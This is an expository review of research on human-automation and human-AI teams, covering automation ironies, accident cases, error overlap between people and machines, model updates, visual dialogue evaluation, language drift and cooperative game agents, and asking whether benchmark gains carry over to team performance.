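Parasuraman and Riley (1997), in *Humans and Automation*, separated the two problems that Wiener and Curry had described together, unnoticed failures and neglected alarms. They distinguished *misuse*, which is relying on automation too much, from *disuse*, which is neglecting it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore how rare the condition is. Suppose an alarm catches every fault but also goes off in 1% of normal hours. If a fault occurs in one hour out of a thousand, about ten alarms in eleven are false. Their third term, *abuse*, refers to designers and managers automating functions without regard to the effect on human performance. The operator's role then becomes a by-product of the automation, which is the arbitrary remainder Bainbridge described. They argued that abuse encourages both misuse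 and disuse.

Mica Endsley, an engineer and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, studies *situation awareness*, a person's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. *From Here to Autonomy* (Endsley, 2017) summarizes several decades of research as an "automation conundrum". The more automated, reliable and robust a system becomes, the less aware the people overseeing it are of the situation, and the less likely they are to be able to take over when they must.

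In terms of the formula, the conundrum is the claim that *c* and *r* fall as *e* falls. Whether the team gets worse depends on whether *c* and *r* fall faster than *e*, and the conundrum doesn't specify how fast they fall.

Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, argued that Bainbridge's problems carry over to AI and added five more. One of them, that AI is still not very intelligent, rests on the chatbots of early 2023 and has dated quickly. The other four are supposed to get worse as AI gets better, so they bear directly on what a benchmark gain is worth:

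- People understand a more intelligent and adaptive system less well, because it has no visible rules and may change after they have learned its habits.
- They become worse at making up for the shortcomings of a more capable system, because they lose track of the situation without knowing it.
- They find it harder to see a more intelligent system's biases and limits, and so to decide when to use it.
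- They find it harder to judge how far to trust a system that communicates more naturally, because fluent, confident prose strips out clues such as where a claim came from, how recent it is and whether other evidence conflicts with it.

Endsley's best evidence is about people failing to notice what they are missing. People who realise that they have lost track can slow down and look harder, but an analysis of 37 studies found that people's ratings of their own awareness were only very weakly related to their scores on objective measures. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that the car's Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported becoming more complacent. According to Endsley, both can be true because Autopilot frees drivers to look around at some moments and lets their minds wander at others. She infers much of the rest of her case from older automation.

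She recommends that developers test an AI system with its users before anyone relies on it where safety is at stake, and again whenever the system changes. The test would measure *c* and *r* by checking whether people notice and overcome the system's failures in realistic conditions.

### Accidents and accident rates

In *Ironies of Automation*, a 2017 review that borrows Bainbridge's title, the accident investigator Barry Strauch compared her predictions with later accidents. Some match closely. On a cruise ship, the captain and a senior officer gave the automatic navigation system unsuitable settings and left the bridge. As the ship's turns grew, the second mate took over by hand, as operators learn to do. He did not know why the turns were growing, and his corrections, like those of Bainbridge's beginner, produced wider and wider swings until the ship leaned 24 degrees. The accident injured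 298 of the 4,454 people on board.

Bainbridge said that automatic control could hide a growing problem by compensating for it. This happened on a Boeing 747 over the Pacific when one engine lost power. The autopilot held the course with ever larger corrections until it reached its limit and disconnected. The plane fell into a spiralling dive, and the pilots regained control seconds before it would have hit the water. Bainbridge also warned that a supervisor without recent practice would be no better placed than the operators to take over. After an oil pipeline burst in Michigan in 2010, alarms sounded almost at once in the control room, but the operators misread them for more than 17 hours and twice restarted the pumps. The supervisors they called in misread the alarms too.

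Strauch also describes three airliners, in 1984, 2009 and 2013, whose crews relied on an automatic throttle to control airspeed and did not notice in time that the speed was wrong. In the 2013 case, the equipment worked as designed. The throttle had stopped controlling the speed after the pilots reduced thrust by hand, and they did not know it could do that. Their airline told pilots to use full automation as much as possible and discouraged even occasional manual flying, which is the opposite of what Bainbridge advised.

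One of Strauch's additions to the list is that automation can hide a weak operator, which matters for anyone who measures teams. In 1994 a captain who had failed two flight examinations, both times after trouble with instrument approaches, crashed near Columbus, Ohio. He usually left such approaches to the autopilot, which flew them precisely, but his aircraft had no automatic speed control. He had managed the speed himself in clear weather, but in cloud and snow he stopped watching it, and the plane stalled. A team score from the clear days would have looked fine, so a useful test of a team has to include conditions in which the automation depends on the operator.

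Accident reports can confirm that Bainbridge's mechanisms exist, but they can't show whether automation does more harm than good, because the crashes it prevents aren't reported. The overall record favours the view that it does more good. Strauch notes that two or three major airline accidents a year were not unusual in the United States around 1983. When he wrote, the two most recent fatal ones were in 2013 and 2009. Cockpits had become far more automated in between. The formula predicts this improvement if machine errors fall faster than human vigilance, although Strauch also credits better procedures, oversight and training. The airlines' record therefore comes from teams that received some of the investment Bainbridge called for, so an office that buys an AI system and trains nobody can't count on the same result.

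### What people do besides catching errors

The formula treats a person as a filter that removes some of the machine's mistakes. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, think this underrates people. They say the engineers and psychologists who fit work to people have too often seen human variability as a defect to train or design away. They argue that systems mostly work because people keep adjusting to conditions the designers did not foresee.

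Their example comes from a 1996 study of operating theatres by Richard Cook and David Woods. A new computer for monitoring heart patients did not show the anaesthetic team what they needed in a usable form, so before each operation technicians connected the sensors, labelled and calibrated each channel, and rearranged the display into what staff came to call the "normal" screen. The machine needed this work to be useful at all, even when its answers were not wrong. A test of the monitor with its channels already set up would wrongly attribute the benefit of the technicians' work to the machine.

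Hollnagel and Dekker also discuss the *substitution principle*, an assumption that Bainbridge did not address explicitly. It holds that new technology can replace an old part, or a person, and have only its intended effects. They argue that this is true only when the parts of a system don't interact. Anyone who predicts a team score by raising M and holding *a* and *c* fixed, as in the simplest version of the letter-sorting example, is relying on the same principle.

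Human variability can also cause harm, as when the crew shut down its only working engine. Hollnagel and Dekker accept that variability has to stay within limits, and they recommend finding those limits by asking workers how they do the job in practice and what gets in their way. But their paper is a conceptual essay built on selected cases, and it gives no way to estimate how much worse a team would perform if a better machine left people with less room to adjust.

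## The case that the fit between person and machine decides

Bainbridge's argument is about what automation does to people. But an upgrade can also hurt a team even if the person stays as skilled and attentive as before, because the new machine may fail on the same cases as the person.

Suppose a person answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. Machine B gets 75 right, including 25 of the 30 that the person gets wrong, so at least one of them is right on 95 questions. Machine C gets 85 right, but only 15 of those 30, so at least one of them is right on 85. Replacing B with C raises the benchmark score by ten points but lowers the highest score the team can reach by choosing between the two answers from 95 to 85.

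| Out of 100 questions | With machine B | With machine C |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 50 | 70 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 25 | 15 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 15 |

The person could correct up to 20 of B's 25 errors. They can't correct any of C's 15 errors because they get those questions wrong too, so the best way to use C is to copy its answers.

B's higher ceiling helps only if the team can tell who is right. When a person works with B, exactly one of them is right on 45 questions. Someone who picks the right answer on half of those scores 72.5, which is worse than B alone, and someone who picks it on two-thirds scores 80. Since anyone can score 85 by copying C, B is the better partner only for a person who would choose correctly on more than 35 of the 45.

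The example also depends on a large rise in *error overlap*, how often the person and the machine fail on the same cases. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 7.5 questions with B and on 4.5 with C, so the better machine would raise the ceiling on their joint score. In the table, the correlation between their errors rises from −0.13 with B to 0.64 with C. A leaderboard can't show this change because it reports only total scores.

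Measuring overlap requires both the person's and the machine's answer to every case. Some medical experiments collect these by having clinicians record a diagnosis, see the machine's, and then make a final decision. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other* (2026) draws on seven studies with this design, including one in which 21 endoscopists diagnosed 504 video clips of abnormal tissue in the bowel.

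### Combining answers by computer

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, worked out how much a computer can gain by combining a human judgment with a machine's. In their model, each judge gives every possible label a score. Let *s* be the judge's strength, meaning how far the correct label's score stands out from the noise, and let ρ be the correlation between the two judges' scores. The accuracy of the best combination then depends on a single number R, where

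R² = (s_H² + s_M² − 2ρ s_H s_M) / (1 − ρ²).

If the correlation stays the same, making the machine stronger improves the combination whenever s_M is greater than ρs_H. At a correlation of 0.4, further gains help once the machine is more than 40% as strong as the person. But a rise in correlation can cancel a gain. For example, a person and a machine might be equally strong, with a correlation of 0.4. Replacing the machine with one that is 10% stronger does not improve the combination if the new machine's correlation with the person is 0.56.

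Steyvers and colleagues tested the model on 1,200 photographs of 16 kinds of object, such as bears, boats and ovens, each at four levels of distortion. The 145 participants gave about 29,000 answers and rated their confidence in each as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks, each with four amounts of training on distorted pictures, labelled the same images. People and networks of comparable accuracy made different kinds of error. The correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a network, about 0.7 between two people, and 0.65 to 0.75 between two networks.

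Steyvers and colleagues asked whether a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of networks. Synergy instead compares the team with a single person and a single machine. They found that mixed pairs win only when the person and the network have fairly similar accuracy. With the correlations they used for their prediction, the formula implies that a machine must be at least 79% as strong as the person to help more than a second person would, and a person must be at least 72% as strong as the machine to help more than a second machine would. Even if human and machine scores were completely uncorrelated, these thresholds would still be about 48% and 41%.

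Confidence also matters because it helps determine which answer to use when a person and a network disagree. On the most distorted images, combining only their labels gave the right answer 63.6% of the time. Combining the same labels with both sides' confidence, and correcting for their typical mistakes, raised that to 74.8%.

Doctors and language models also make different errors. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025) used over 2,000 written case descriptions with known diagnoses and found that mixed groups were more accurate than groups of only doctors or only models. The study covered over 40,000 diagnoses by medical professionals and five leading models, according to the Max Planck Society's summary, *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*. Groups of models outperformed 85% of the human diagnosticians on average, but when the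 models failed, people often knew the right answer. Adding just one model to a group of people, or one person to a group of models, substantially improved the result.

But the groups were simulated. A computer combined diagnoses that people and models had made separately, so the study measures the potential benefit of combining people and models that make different errors. It doesn't test whether a doctor who sees a model's diagnosis would know when to accept it. Seeing the model's answer first might even remove some of the benefit, because the doctor may no longer make an independent judgment. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compares giving people AI advice with combining independent judgments, and favours combining them.

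Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals*, make the stronger claim that above a certain correlation between human and machine errors, no rule that uses only the two answers and the confidence in them can beat the better of the two alone. They tested this on 4,000 human-machine pairs from the distorted photographs. Pairs below the threshold gained 4.2 points on average, while pairs above it gained 0.3, which is indistinguishable from zero. Gains were also larger when the person and the machine differed more in how well their confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

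These results are good evidence that low overlap helps, but the threshold is doubtful. The published formula is an approximation for judges who do little better than guessing. For two judges who are each right 80% of the time, it gives a threshold of 3.2, but a correlation can't exceed 1. The claim that no gain is possible above the threshold also conflicts with the formula of Steyvers and colleagues. For two equally strong judges, that formula reduces to R² = 2s²/(1 + ρ), so the gain over s² shrinks as the correlation ρ rises but reaches zero only at ρ = 1, when the judges are identical.

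### Counting the same evidence twice

A person who receives advice has to combine it with their own judgment without a computer's help, and may not know how much of the advice is new. If a colleague and a machine both read the same misleading report, their agreement is little evidence that the report is right. Treating shared evidence as independent is a mistake psychologists call *correlation neglect*.

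Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, built a model of what this mistake costs. A worker must choose between two equally likely answers. The worker and the AI each have some clues, and some clues may be common to both. Four quantities determine how well the worker does with the AI's help:

- *Capability* (τ_H for the human and τ_A for the AI) is the total strength of a party's clues. Alone, a party with capability τ is right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A capability of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 76% and 2 gives 84%.
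- *Overlap* (λ) is the share of the AI's clues that the worker already has.
- *Awareness* (α) is the share of the overlap that the worker allows for. At 1 the worker judges the overlap correctly, and at 0 the worker treats everything from the AI as new.
- *Trust* (β) multiplies the weight that the worker gives to the AI's evidence. At 1 the worker applies no discount, and at 0.5 the worker gives it half as much weight.

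The worker adds up the evidence from both sides and chooses the answer that the total favours. The weights on the human and AI evidence are

w_H = (τ_H − αλτ_A) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A)

w_A = βτ_H(1 − αλ) / (τ_H − α²λ²τ_A),

and the team score is

T = Φ( (w_Hτ_H + w_Aτ_A) / √(2(w_H²τ_H + w_A²τ_A + 2λw_Hw_Aτ_A)) ).

The top of the fraction is the average pull towards the right answer, and the bottom is the noise. The last term under the root comes from the shared clues, because one that happens to mislead will mislead the worker twice.

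A team whose awareness and trust both equal 1 is at least as accurate as either member alone, as with any rational use of advice. Kong and colleagues show that in their model the team is more accurate than both unless one member already has all of the other's clues. If a team in this model does worse than one of its members, the cause must be how the worker uses the AI, because overlap in clues alone can make advice useless but not harmful.

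The picture changes for a worker who ignores overlap completely (α = 0). Kong and colleagues then find up to three regions. If the AI is weak and its clues are mostly redundant, the person does best alone, because double counting costs more than the few new clues are worth. If the AI is strong enough, it does best alone, because the worker's own evidence gets too much weight. The team is best in between. The boundaries are

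τ_aug = τ_H(β + 2λ − 2)/β

τ_auto = τ_H(2β − 1 + √((2β − 1)² + 8βλ))/(4βλ).

The team beats the person when the AI's capability is above τ_aug, and it beats the AI when that capability is below τ_auto. If τ_aug is zero or negative, any AI helps. The table applies these formulas to a worker who trusts the AI fully and has a capability of 1, which corresponds to scoring 76.0% alone.

| Overlap | Person alone is best if the AI alone scores | Team is best if the AI alone scores | AI alone is best if it scores | Team score when the AI alone also scores 76.0% |
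|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | never | below 86.2% | above 86.2% | 81.0% |
| 0.6 | below 62.4% | 62.4% to 80.0% | above 80.0% | 78.5% |
| 0.9 | below 73.6% | 73.6% to 76.8% | above 76.8% | 76.6% |

At an overlap of 0.9, a better AI can make the team worse. If the AI's capability rises from 0.1 to 0.3, its own score rises from about 58.8% to 65.1%, but the team's score falls from about 75.4% to 75.1%. At both capability levels, the team scores lower than the worker would alone. With a rational worker, the team's score would instead rise from 76.0% to 76.1%.

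The reversal is small. The AI gains about six points and the team loses 0.3, a carry-over rate of about −0.05. The team's score is close to its lowest when the AI's capability is 0.3, so with this much overlap a worker never loses more than about one point compared with working alone. Lower trust reduces the loss further. If the worker gives the AI's evidence half its proper weight, the team scores 75.9% with the weaker AI and 75.8% with the stronger one. But a distrustful worker also wastes more of a strong AI's evidence, so the AI overtakes the team at a lower capability.

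A worker who ignores overlap can be harmed only if overlap exceeds 1 − β/2, or more than half at full trust. Kong and colleagues estimated overlap from ChatBench, an experiment where online workers answered multiple-choice questions with a language model's help. Overlap was about 0.07 for GPT-4o and 0.13 for the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. By subject, it was about 0.20 in mathematics, 0.04 in physics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Because the workers gave the AI only about a quarter of the rational weight, overlap would have to exceed about 0.86 to cause harm. The data also show that they did not ignore overlap completely.

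In this comparison, the stronger model had fewer clues in common with people, the opposite of what happened in the switch from machine B to machine C. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the estimates rest on rough measures, such as whether a worker felt "somewhat confident" or "very confident". But the claim that upgrades usually bring more overlap would need evidence from elsewhere.

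### Updates that break what people have learned

A machine can also fit a person badly because it no longer behaves as the person expects. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduces an experiment on updates with a hypothetical doctor who has learned over a year that an AI system is reliable for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the system with a version that is right 98% of the time instead of 95%, but whose errors fall on elderly patients. The doctor still trusts it for those patients, and so accepts errors that the old version did not make.

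The researchers built an online game in which workers decided whether objects of various shapes, colours and sizes were defective. An AI called Marvin recommended an answer. Workers earned 4 cents for accepting a correct recommendation and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing. The researchers assigned the correct answers at random, so workers could not get better at the task itself. They could only learn which kinds of objects Marvin got wrong, such as blue squares.

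Marvin was right on 80% of objects at first, so accepting all its answers earned nothing on average. After 75 of the 150 objects, its accuracy rose to 85%. For some workers, the errors stayed within the same group of objects. For others, the update was *compatible*, meaning it introduced no new errors, as when Marvin went from failing on blue squares to failing only on small blue squares. For the rest, Marvin failed on objects it had previously gotten right.

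Compatible updates raised the team's earnings. After the incompatible update, teams earned less than teams whose AI stayed at 80% accuracy. Under the experiment's payments, a worker who knows exactly when the old Marvin fails earns an average of 3.2 cents per object. If all of the new Marvin's errors fall on objects where the worker has learned to trust it, keeping the same habits earns only 0.2 cents, even though accepting every recommendation would now earn 1 cent.

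This is a clear case, with real people, in which a higher machine-alone score lowers the team score. But the game penalized errors steeply, and knowledge of the machine was the only useful skill. The workers also began to relearn when they could trust Marvin, so some of the loss was temporary. A new user with no habits to unlearn would not have this loss. But a team that receives frequent updates could perform worse after each one while its members relearn.

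Bansal and colleagues also checked whether ordinary training produces compatible updates. They trained models on 200 examples and again on 5,000, then measured the share of the old model's correct answers that the new one also got right. Across three tasks and two kinds of model, this share ranged from 40%, for predicting deaths in hospital, to 76%, although the new model always performed better overall. Developers can raise the share by adding a penalty for new errors during training. The first gains in compatibility reduce accuracy only a little, but near-perfect compatibility can reduce it a lot.

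### Training a machine for its partner

If fit matters, developers could train a machine directly for the team score. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate*, tried this for a person who either accepts a recommendation or ignores it and solves the problem alone. In their main set-up, a correct decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1 point. The person always solves problems correctly, but loses half a point for the effort. The person should therefore accept a recommendation only if the machine is at least 75% confident. Below that level, the person ignores the machine's answer, so a developer can give up accuracy there to get more correct answers that the person will accept.

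On an artificial dataset designed to show this effect, a simple model trained for team performance was 69.3% accurate, compared with 85.8% for the same kind of model trained for accuracy. Yet the team's average reward was 0.654 with the less accurate model and 0.593 with the more accurate one, so choosing by accuracy alone would have meant choosing the worse partner.

The results on real data are much weaker. Bansal and colleagues used four datasets, covering two kinds of credit decision, repeat offending and deaths in hospital. Training for the team usually raised *expected* reward, which they calculated from the probability that the machine gave to the correct answer, but it lowered the reward from the actual decisions on all four datasets, with both types of model. On one credit dataset, the retrained simple model's predictions were uncertain in every case, so the person made every decision.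 The study shows that the most accurate machine need not be the best partner, but on the real datasets the machine trained for accuracy earned more. The people were also simulated and followed the rule for accepting advice perfectly.

*Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* (Amin, Yin and Khanna, 2026) models people in a less idealized way. They follow their own judgment when they feel confident. When they don't, they may follow the machine, and they are more likely to do so if it usually agrees with them in the cases where they feel confident. If a machine trained to cover human weaknesses neglects those cases, it will contradict people about things they know, and they will be less likely to follow it when they need help.

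The researchers tested several ways of training on photographs of five kinds of everyday object and five dog breeds. People tend to recognise the objects confidently and struggle with the breeds. The researchers estimated human answers and confidence from 4,644 labels that people had given to 500 images, and used these estimates to simulate the team decisions. Unaided people scored 65.1%.

| How the researchers trained the machine | Machine alone | Team |
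|---|---|---|
| For its own accuracy | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| To agree with people where they are confident | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| To be right where people are unsure | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| For the team score | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Two specialists, with the more confident one answering | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The machine trained for its own accuracy scores 4.9 points higher alone than the machine trained for the team, but its team score is 1.8 points lower, a carry-over rate of about −0.36. The second and third machines score within a point of each other alone, but their team scores differ by more than nine points.

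The last system combines the second and third machines. One specializes in agreeing with people where they are confident, the other in being right where people are unsure, and the person sees the answer from whichever machine is more confident. Amin, Yin and Khanna stress that the combined system makes the best partner even though each specialist alone is less accurate than the standard machine. But the combined system is also by far the most accurate machine in the table, so its success fits equally well with the view that benchmark gains carry over to work with people. The researchers had also stopped training the individual models early, at about human accuracy, so that people could still contribute.

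The combined system would also score 7.5 points higher without the person. Fit matters most when choosing between machines near the person's level. In the 100-question example, a machine that got 96 right would beat the person and machine B even if they always picked the right answer when either had it. This would be true even if the person also made every error the 96-point machine made. People can still improve on the answers of a machine that is far ahead of them if they have evidence it can't get. For example, a doctor might have examined a patient when the machine has only the patient's file.

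## The case from visual dialogue agents, and how supervising a machine differs

In a visual dialogue, only the machine has the image, and the person must ask questions to find out what is in it. Researchers usually test such a machine by pairing it with a second program that asks the questions. The view that the measured gain depends on the test partner rests on an experiment in which an apparent improvement disappeared when people replaced the second program.

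### An image-guessing game

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Cooperative Visual Dialog Agents with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built the two programs, a questioner bot and an answerer bot. The questioner starts with a one-sentence caption of an image that only the answerer has. It asks the answerer ten questions and estimates the image's visual features. A computer then sorts about 9,500 images by how closely they match the estimate. The pair scores better the higher the correct image ranks.

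Both bots first learned by imitating conversations in which one person questioned another about a picture. Das and colleagues call this version supervised. They then trained the bots by reinforcement learning, having them talk to each other and rewarding both whenever an exchange brought the estimate closer to the real image. The reinforcement-trained pair ranked the correct image more than three percentile points higher than the supervised pair did. It also gave more detailed answers, while the supervised answerer often gave replies such as "I can't tell".

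Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, tested whether people would benefit from the improvement. They kept the answerer, called ALICE, and replaced the questioner with people. They chose to test the answerer because people would be more likely to use it than the questioner, for example when a blind person asks about a photograph.

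In the game GuessWhich, the player and ALICE receive the same computer-written caption, and the player sees a set of similar images that includes the secret one. The player asks one question in each of nine rounds and picks the most likely image after every answer. At the end, the player clicks on images until they find the secret one. The team's score is the number of clicks, so lower is better. Each player played ten games with either the supervised or the reinforcement-trained ALICE, and was paid $5 plus a bonus of up to $3 for good guesses. Each version had 28 complete sets of games, for a total of 560 games.

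Players needed 6.86 guesses on average with the supervised ALICE and 7.19 with the reinforcement-trained one. They did slightly worse with the reinforcement-trained version, but the difference is well within the range of chance (p = 0.44). Players also rated the two versions about equally for accuracy, detail, fluency and three other qualities. With either version, they needed about a quarter fewer guesses than someone choosing at random.

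Chattopadhyay and colleagues also report a second measure, the mean reciprocal rank, which averages scores of 1 for a correct first guess, 1/2 for a correct second guess and so on. They write that the reinforcement-trained ALICE did better on this measure, but their table lists 0.25 for that version and 0.27 for the supervised one. Both figures have a margin of error of plus or minus 0.03, so the discrepancy doesn't affect the conclusion that players did about equally well with both.

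### Which half of the pair improved

Chattopadhyay and colleagues concluded that there is a disconnect between measuring AI in isolation and measuring it with people, but their results suggest a narrower explanation. They also had the bots play in every combination of questioner and answerer and counted the guesses each pair needed.

| Who asks the questions and guesses | With the supervised ALICE | With the reinforcement-trained ALICE |
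|---|---|---|
| A person | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| The supervised questioner bot | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| The reinforcement-trained questioner bot | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Upgrading both bots cuts the number of guesses from 5.6 to 4.7. Upgrading only the questioner has the same effect, while upgrading only ALICE, the answerer, cuts the number by 0.3. ALICE therefore accounts for between zero and a third of the gain, depending on which bot is upgraded first. The people in GuessWhich took the questioner's place, so they could benefit only from ALICE's small improvement.

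Chattopadhyay and colleagues noticed that the choice of ALICE made little difference to the bot pairs, but they did not draw this conclusion from it. They gave no margins of error for those pairs, so the split is approximate.

Another experiment explains why a better answerer could hardly raise the score. In *Examining Cooperation in Visual Dialog Models*, Mironenco, Kianfar and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the supervised pair and corrupted the answers and the caption separately. With both intact, the correct image ended at the 92.6th percentile. Replacing every word of every answer with a random word lowered it only to the 91.7th. Doing the same to the caption lowered it to the 52.5th, close to the 50th expected from random guessing. The questioner's guesses therefore depended mainly on the caption and very little on the answers. Mironenco and colleagues did not test the reinforcement-trained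 bots, which may have used the answers more.

This may also be why the bots needed fewer guesses than people did, since a questioner that barely uses ALICE's answers can't be misled by its mistakes. Chattopadhyay and colleagues saw players go astray after a single wrong answer.

People did benefit from reinforcement learning when they read a finished conversation between two bots. Das and colleagues showed people such a conversation and asked them to pick out the image it described from a set of 16. The correct image had an average rank of 3.70 among their guesses when the bots were trained with supervised learning, and 2.73 when they were trained with reinforcement learning. These readers had the improved bot's questions as well as ALICE's answers, whereas GuessWhich players had to think of their own questions. The comparison can't separate the effect of better questions from that of better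 answers, but it counts against the idea that reinforcement learning helped only other programs.

### How much 560 games can show

A result that isn't significant can mean that there is no difference or that the experiment was too small to detect one. A rough calculation from the published margins of error suggests that, with the reinforcement-trained ALICE, the true change could be anything from about 0.4 fewer guesses to 1.1 more. If the bot pair's whole gain of 0.9 guesses had carried over to people, the result would very probably have looked different.

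But the human results for ALICE shouldn't be compared with 0.9, because ALICE contributed at most 0.3 to the bots' gain. The human results are consistent with a saving of 0.3 guesses, so the experiment can't rule out that ALICE's improvement carried over in full. An experiment of this size would detect a difference that small only about 12% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about thirteen times as many games, or more than 7,000. Even that number is too low if the margins treat a player's ten games as independent, since some players are better than others.

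GuessWhich therefore shows that a pair's score can't be credited to one of its members, not that a better answerer fails to help people. Before claiming that either member has improved, a developer can change one at a time, as in the table.

### A questioner that people answer

If this reading is right, a gain should survive when the improved part stays in the team. Zhou, Arnold and Yu (2019), in *Building Task-Oriented Visual Dialog Systems Through Alternative Optimization*, tested this by reversing the roles. The bot asked a person five questions about an image only the person was looking at, then guessed which of 20 images it was. They compared the reinforcement-trained questioner from Das and colleagues with two versions of their own, which also made a provisional guess after every answer. Six students played the games.

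| Questioner | Percentile with an answerer bot | Games won with people, captions from the dataset | Games won with people, captions the players wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older bot, reinforcement-trained | 94.8 | 59.6% | 29.2% |
| New bot, supervised | 96.1 | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| New bot, reinforcement-trained | 96.8 | 67.5% | 67.6% |

The three bots ranked in the same order with people as in the machine test in both conditions, which is enough for someone choosing among them, but the sizes of the gaps differed. The two new bots were only 0.7 percentile points apart in the machine test, and people did not do significantly better with either one when the captions came from the dataset. When players wrote their own captions, the reinforcement-trained bot won 27 percentage points more often.

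The machine test used only captions from the dataset on which the bots had trained, so it didn't reveal that two of the bots would do much worse with a description in someone else's words. We can't use these figures to estimate how much of a gain on the machine test carries over to people, because there were only six students and a percentile among thousands of images isn't on the same scale as a win among 20. But the figures do show that testing with a machine partner can hide large differences between bots as well as inflate small ones.

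### Drift away from human language

Reinforcement learning can also damage the language that a person and a machine need to communicate. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, describe how dialogue agents that first learn from human text and then train only to complete a task gradually lose the grammar and meaning of the language, which researchers call *language drift*. Two programs that train together can end up using any code that completes the task, and the reward doesn't favour one that people understand.

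Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019), in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, measured the damage with two programs, one that translated French into English and another that translated that English into German. They rewarded the first program only when its English helped the second produce the right German. They scored both steps with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

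| Training | German at the end | English in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.3 | 27.2 |
| Only the second program learns | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Both learn, with no constraint | 24.5 | 12.4 |
| Both learn, with rewards for natural English and for matching a picture | 27.9 | 26.2 |

Unconstrained training raised the pair's German score by eight points and cut the quality of the English by more than half. Someone judging the pair only by its German would have seen an improvement, even though a person who had to read the English would have been much worse off. Most of the gain didn't require the English to drift, since the German reached 22.4 when only the second program learned. The last row shows that drift is avoidable, because the German improved further under constraints that kept the English close to ordinary English and tied it to a picture of the scene.

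Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, protected the language more directly. Their speaker program had to describe one of two images so that a listener could tell which it was. They trained a captioning model on human captions and then froze it, so reinforcement learning could only change how the speaker chose among 20 captions from that model. This speaker communicated better with human listeners than speakers trained by the other methods they compared.

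The same study shows why training for the task is worthwhile, since a caption in good English can still leave out the detail the listener needs. In a test with human speakers and listeners, listeners picked the right one of two similar images 81% of the time when they received a random human-written caption, and 97% of the time when the speaker had both images and chose the caption that set the target apart.

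Zhou and colleagues also trained a version of their questioner without the step that kept its English natural. It had the highest score with the answerer bot, 96.88 against 96.81 for the version they tested with people, so a developer who chose by the machine test alone would have picked it. But its wording strayed further from human questions, scoring 364 on a measure of that difference, compared with 55 for the version tested with people.

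### Partners trained on themselves

Two programs can develop shared conventions beyond language. In *self-play*, a program can learn a game by playing with copies of itself. This has produced superhuman players of competitive games such as Go, where an opponent's mistake only helps the program. In a cooperative game, however, a program whose strategy depends on its partner making the best move can do badly when the partner makes a different one.

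Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, tested this with a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and serve as many onion soups as they can. They trained some agents only with other agents, and another with a rough model of human play built from about 16 games between people in each kitchen. Then 60 people each played with one kind of agent in five kitchens.

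The agents that had trained with each other scored excellently when paired with agents like themselves. With people, the agent trained on the human model did better in three kitchens and about as well as the best of the others in the remaining two. The agents that had trained with each other had rigid habits. In a ring-shaped kitchen, they played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and kept bumping into people until the person gave way. In another kitchen, they used only one of two pots, so they stood waiting while the person filled the other.

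The gap was smaller with real people than with a simulated human partner. Carroll and colleagues think this is because people worked out the agent's habits and adjusted to them, which the simulated partner couldn't do. A test with a simulated partner can therefore underrate a human-AI team as well as overrate it.

Later agents have reduced the problem by training with more varied partners. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) describes an agent that learned many ways of playing and then played with 25 people in the ring-shaped kitchen. It was the only one of four agents to exceed the average score that people achieved with an expert human partner. The training partners have to vary in what they want as well as in how they move. In an example from *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023), a person wants to make tomato soup, but an agent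 trained with a population of partners keeps adding onions, which makes the soup worthless.

The largest gaps are in Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Players see their partner's cards but not their own, and can exchange only a few hints about colour or number. Good play depends on conventions about what a hint implies. Carroll and colleagues mention agents that came to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to mean that the partner's newest card was safe to play, a convention no person would guess.

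*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) collects published scores for many agents, three of which have results with every kind of partner.

| Agent | With a copy of itself | With other AI agents | With people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAD+AUX, which learned by self-play | 24.0 | 21.1 | 9.2 |
| Other-Play, which learned to avoid private conventions | 24.1 | 22.5 | 15.8 |
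| Intentional AI, which follows rules based on human play | 12.6 | 13.8 | 15.0 |

The first two agents score almost the same when paired with copies of themselves, but their scores with people differ by more than six points. Intentional AI scores about half as much as SAD+AUX when paired with its own copy, but far more when paired with people. For comparison, pairs of people on one online platform average 17, according to *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021). Siu and colleagues warn that the scores come from experiments with different conditions. The human results for Other-Play also come from only a few players.

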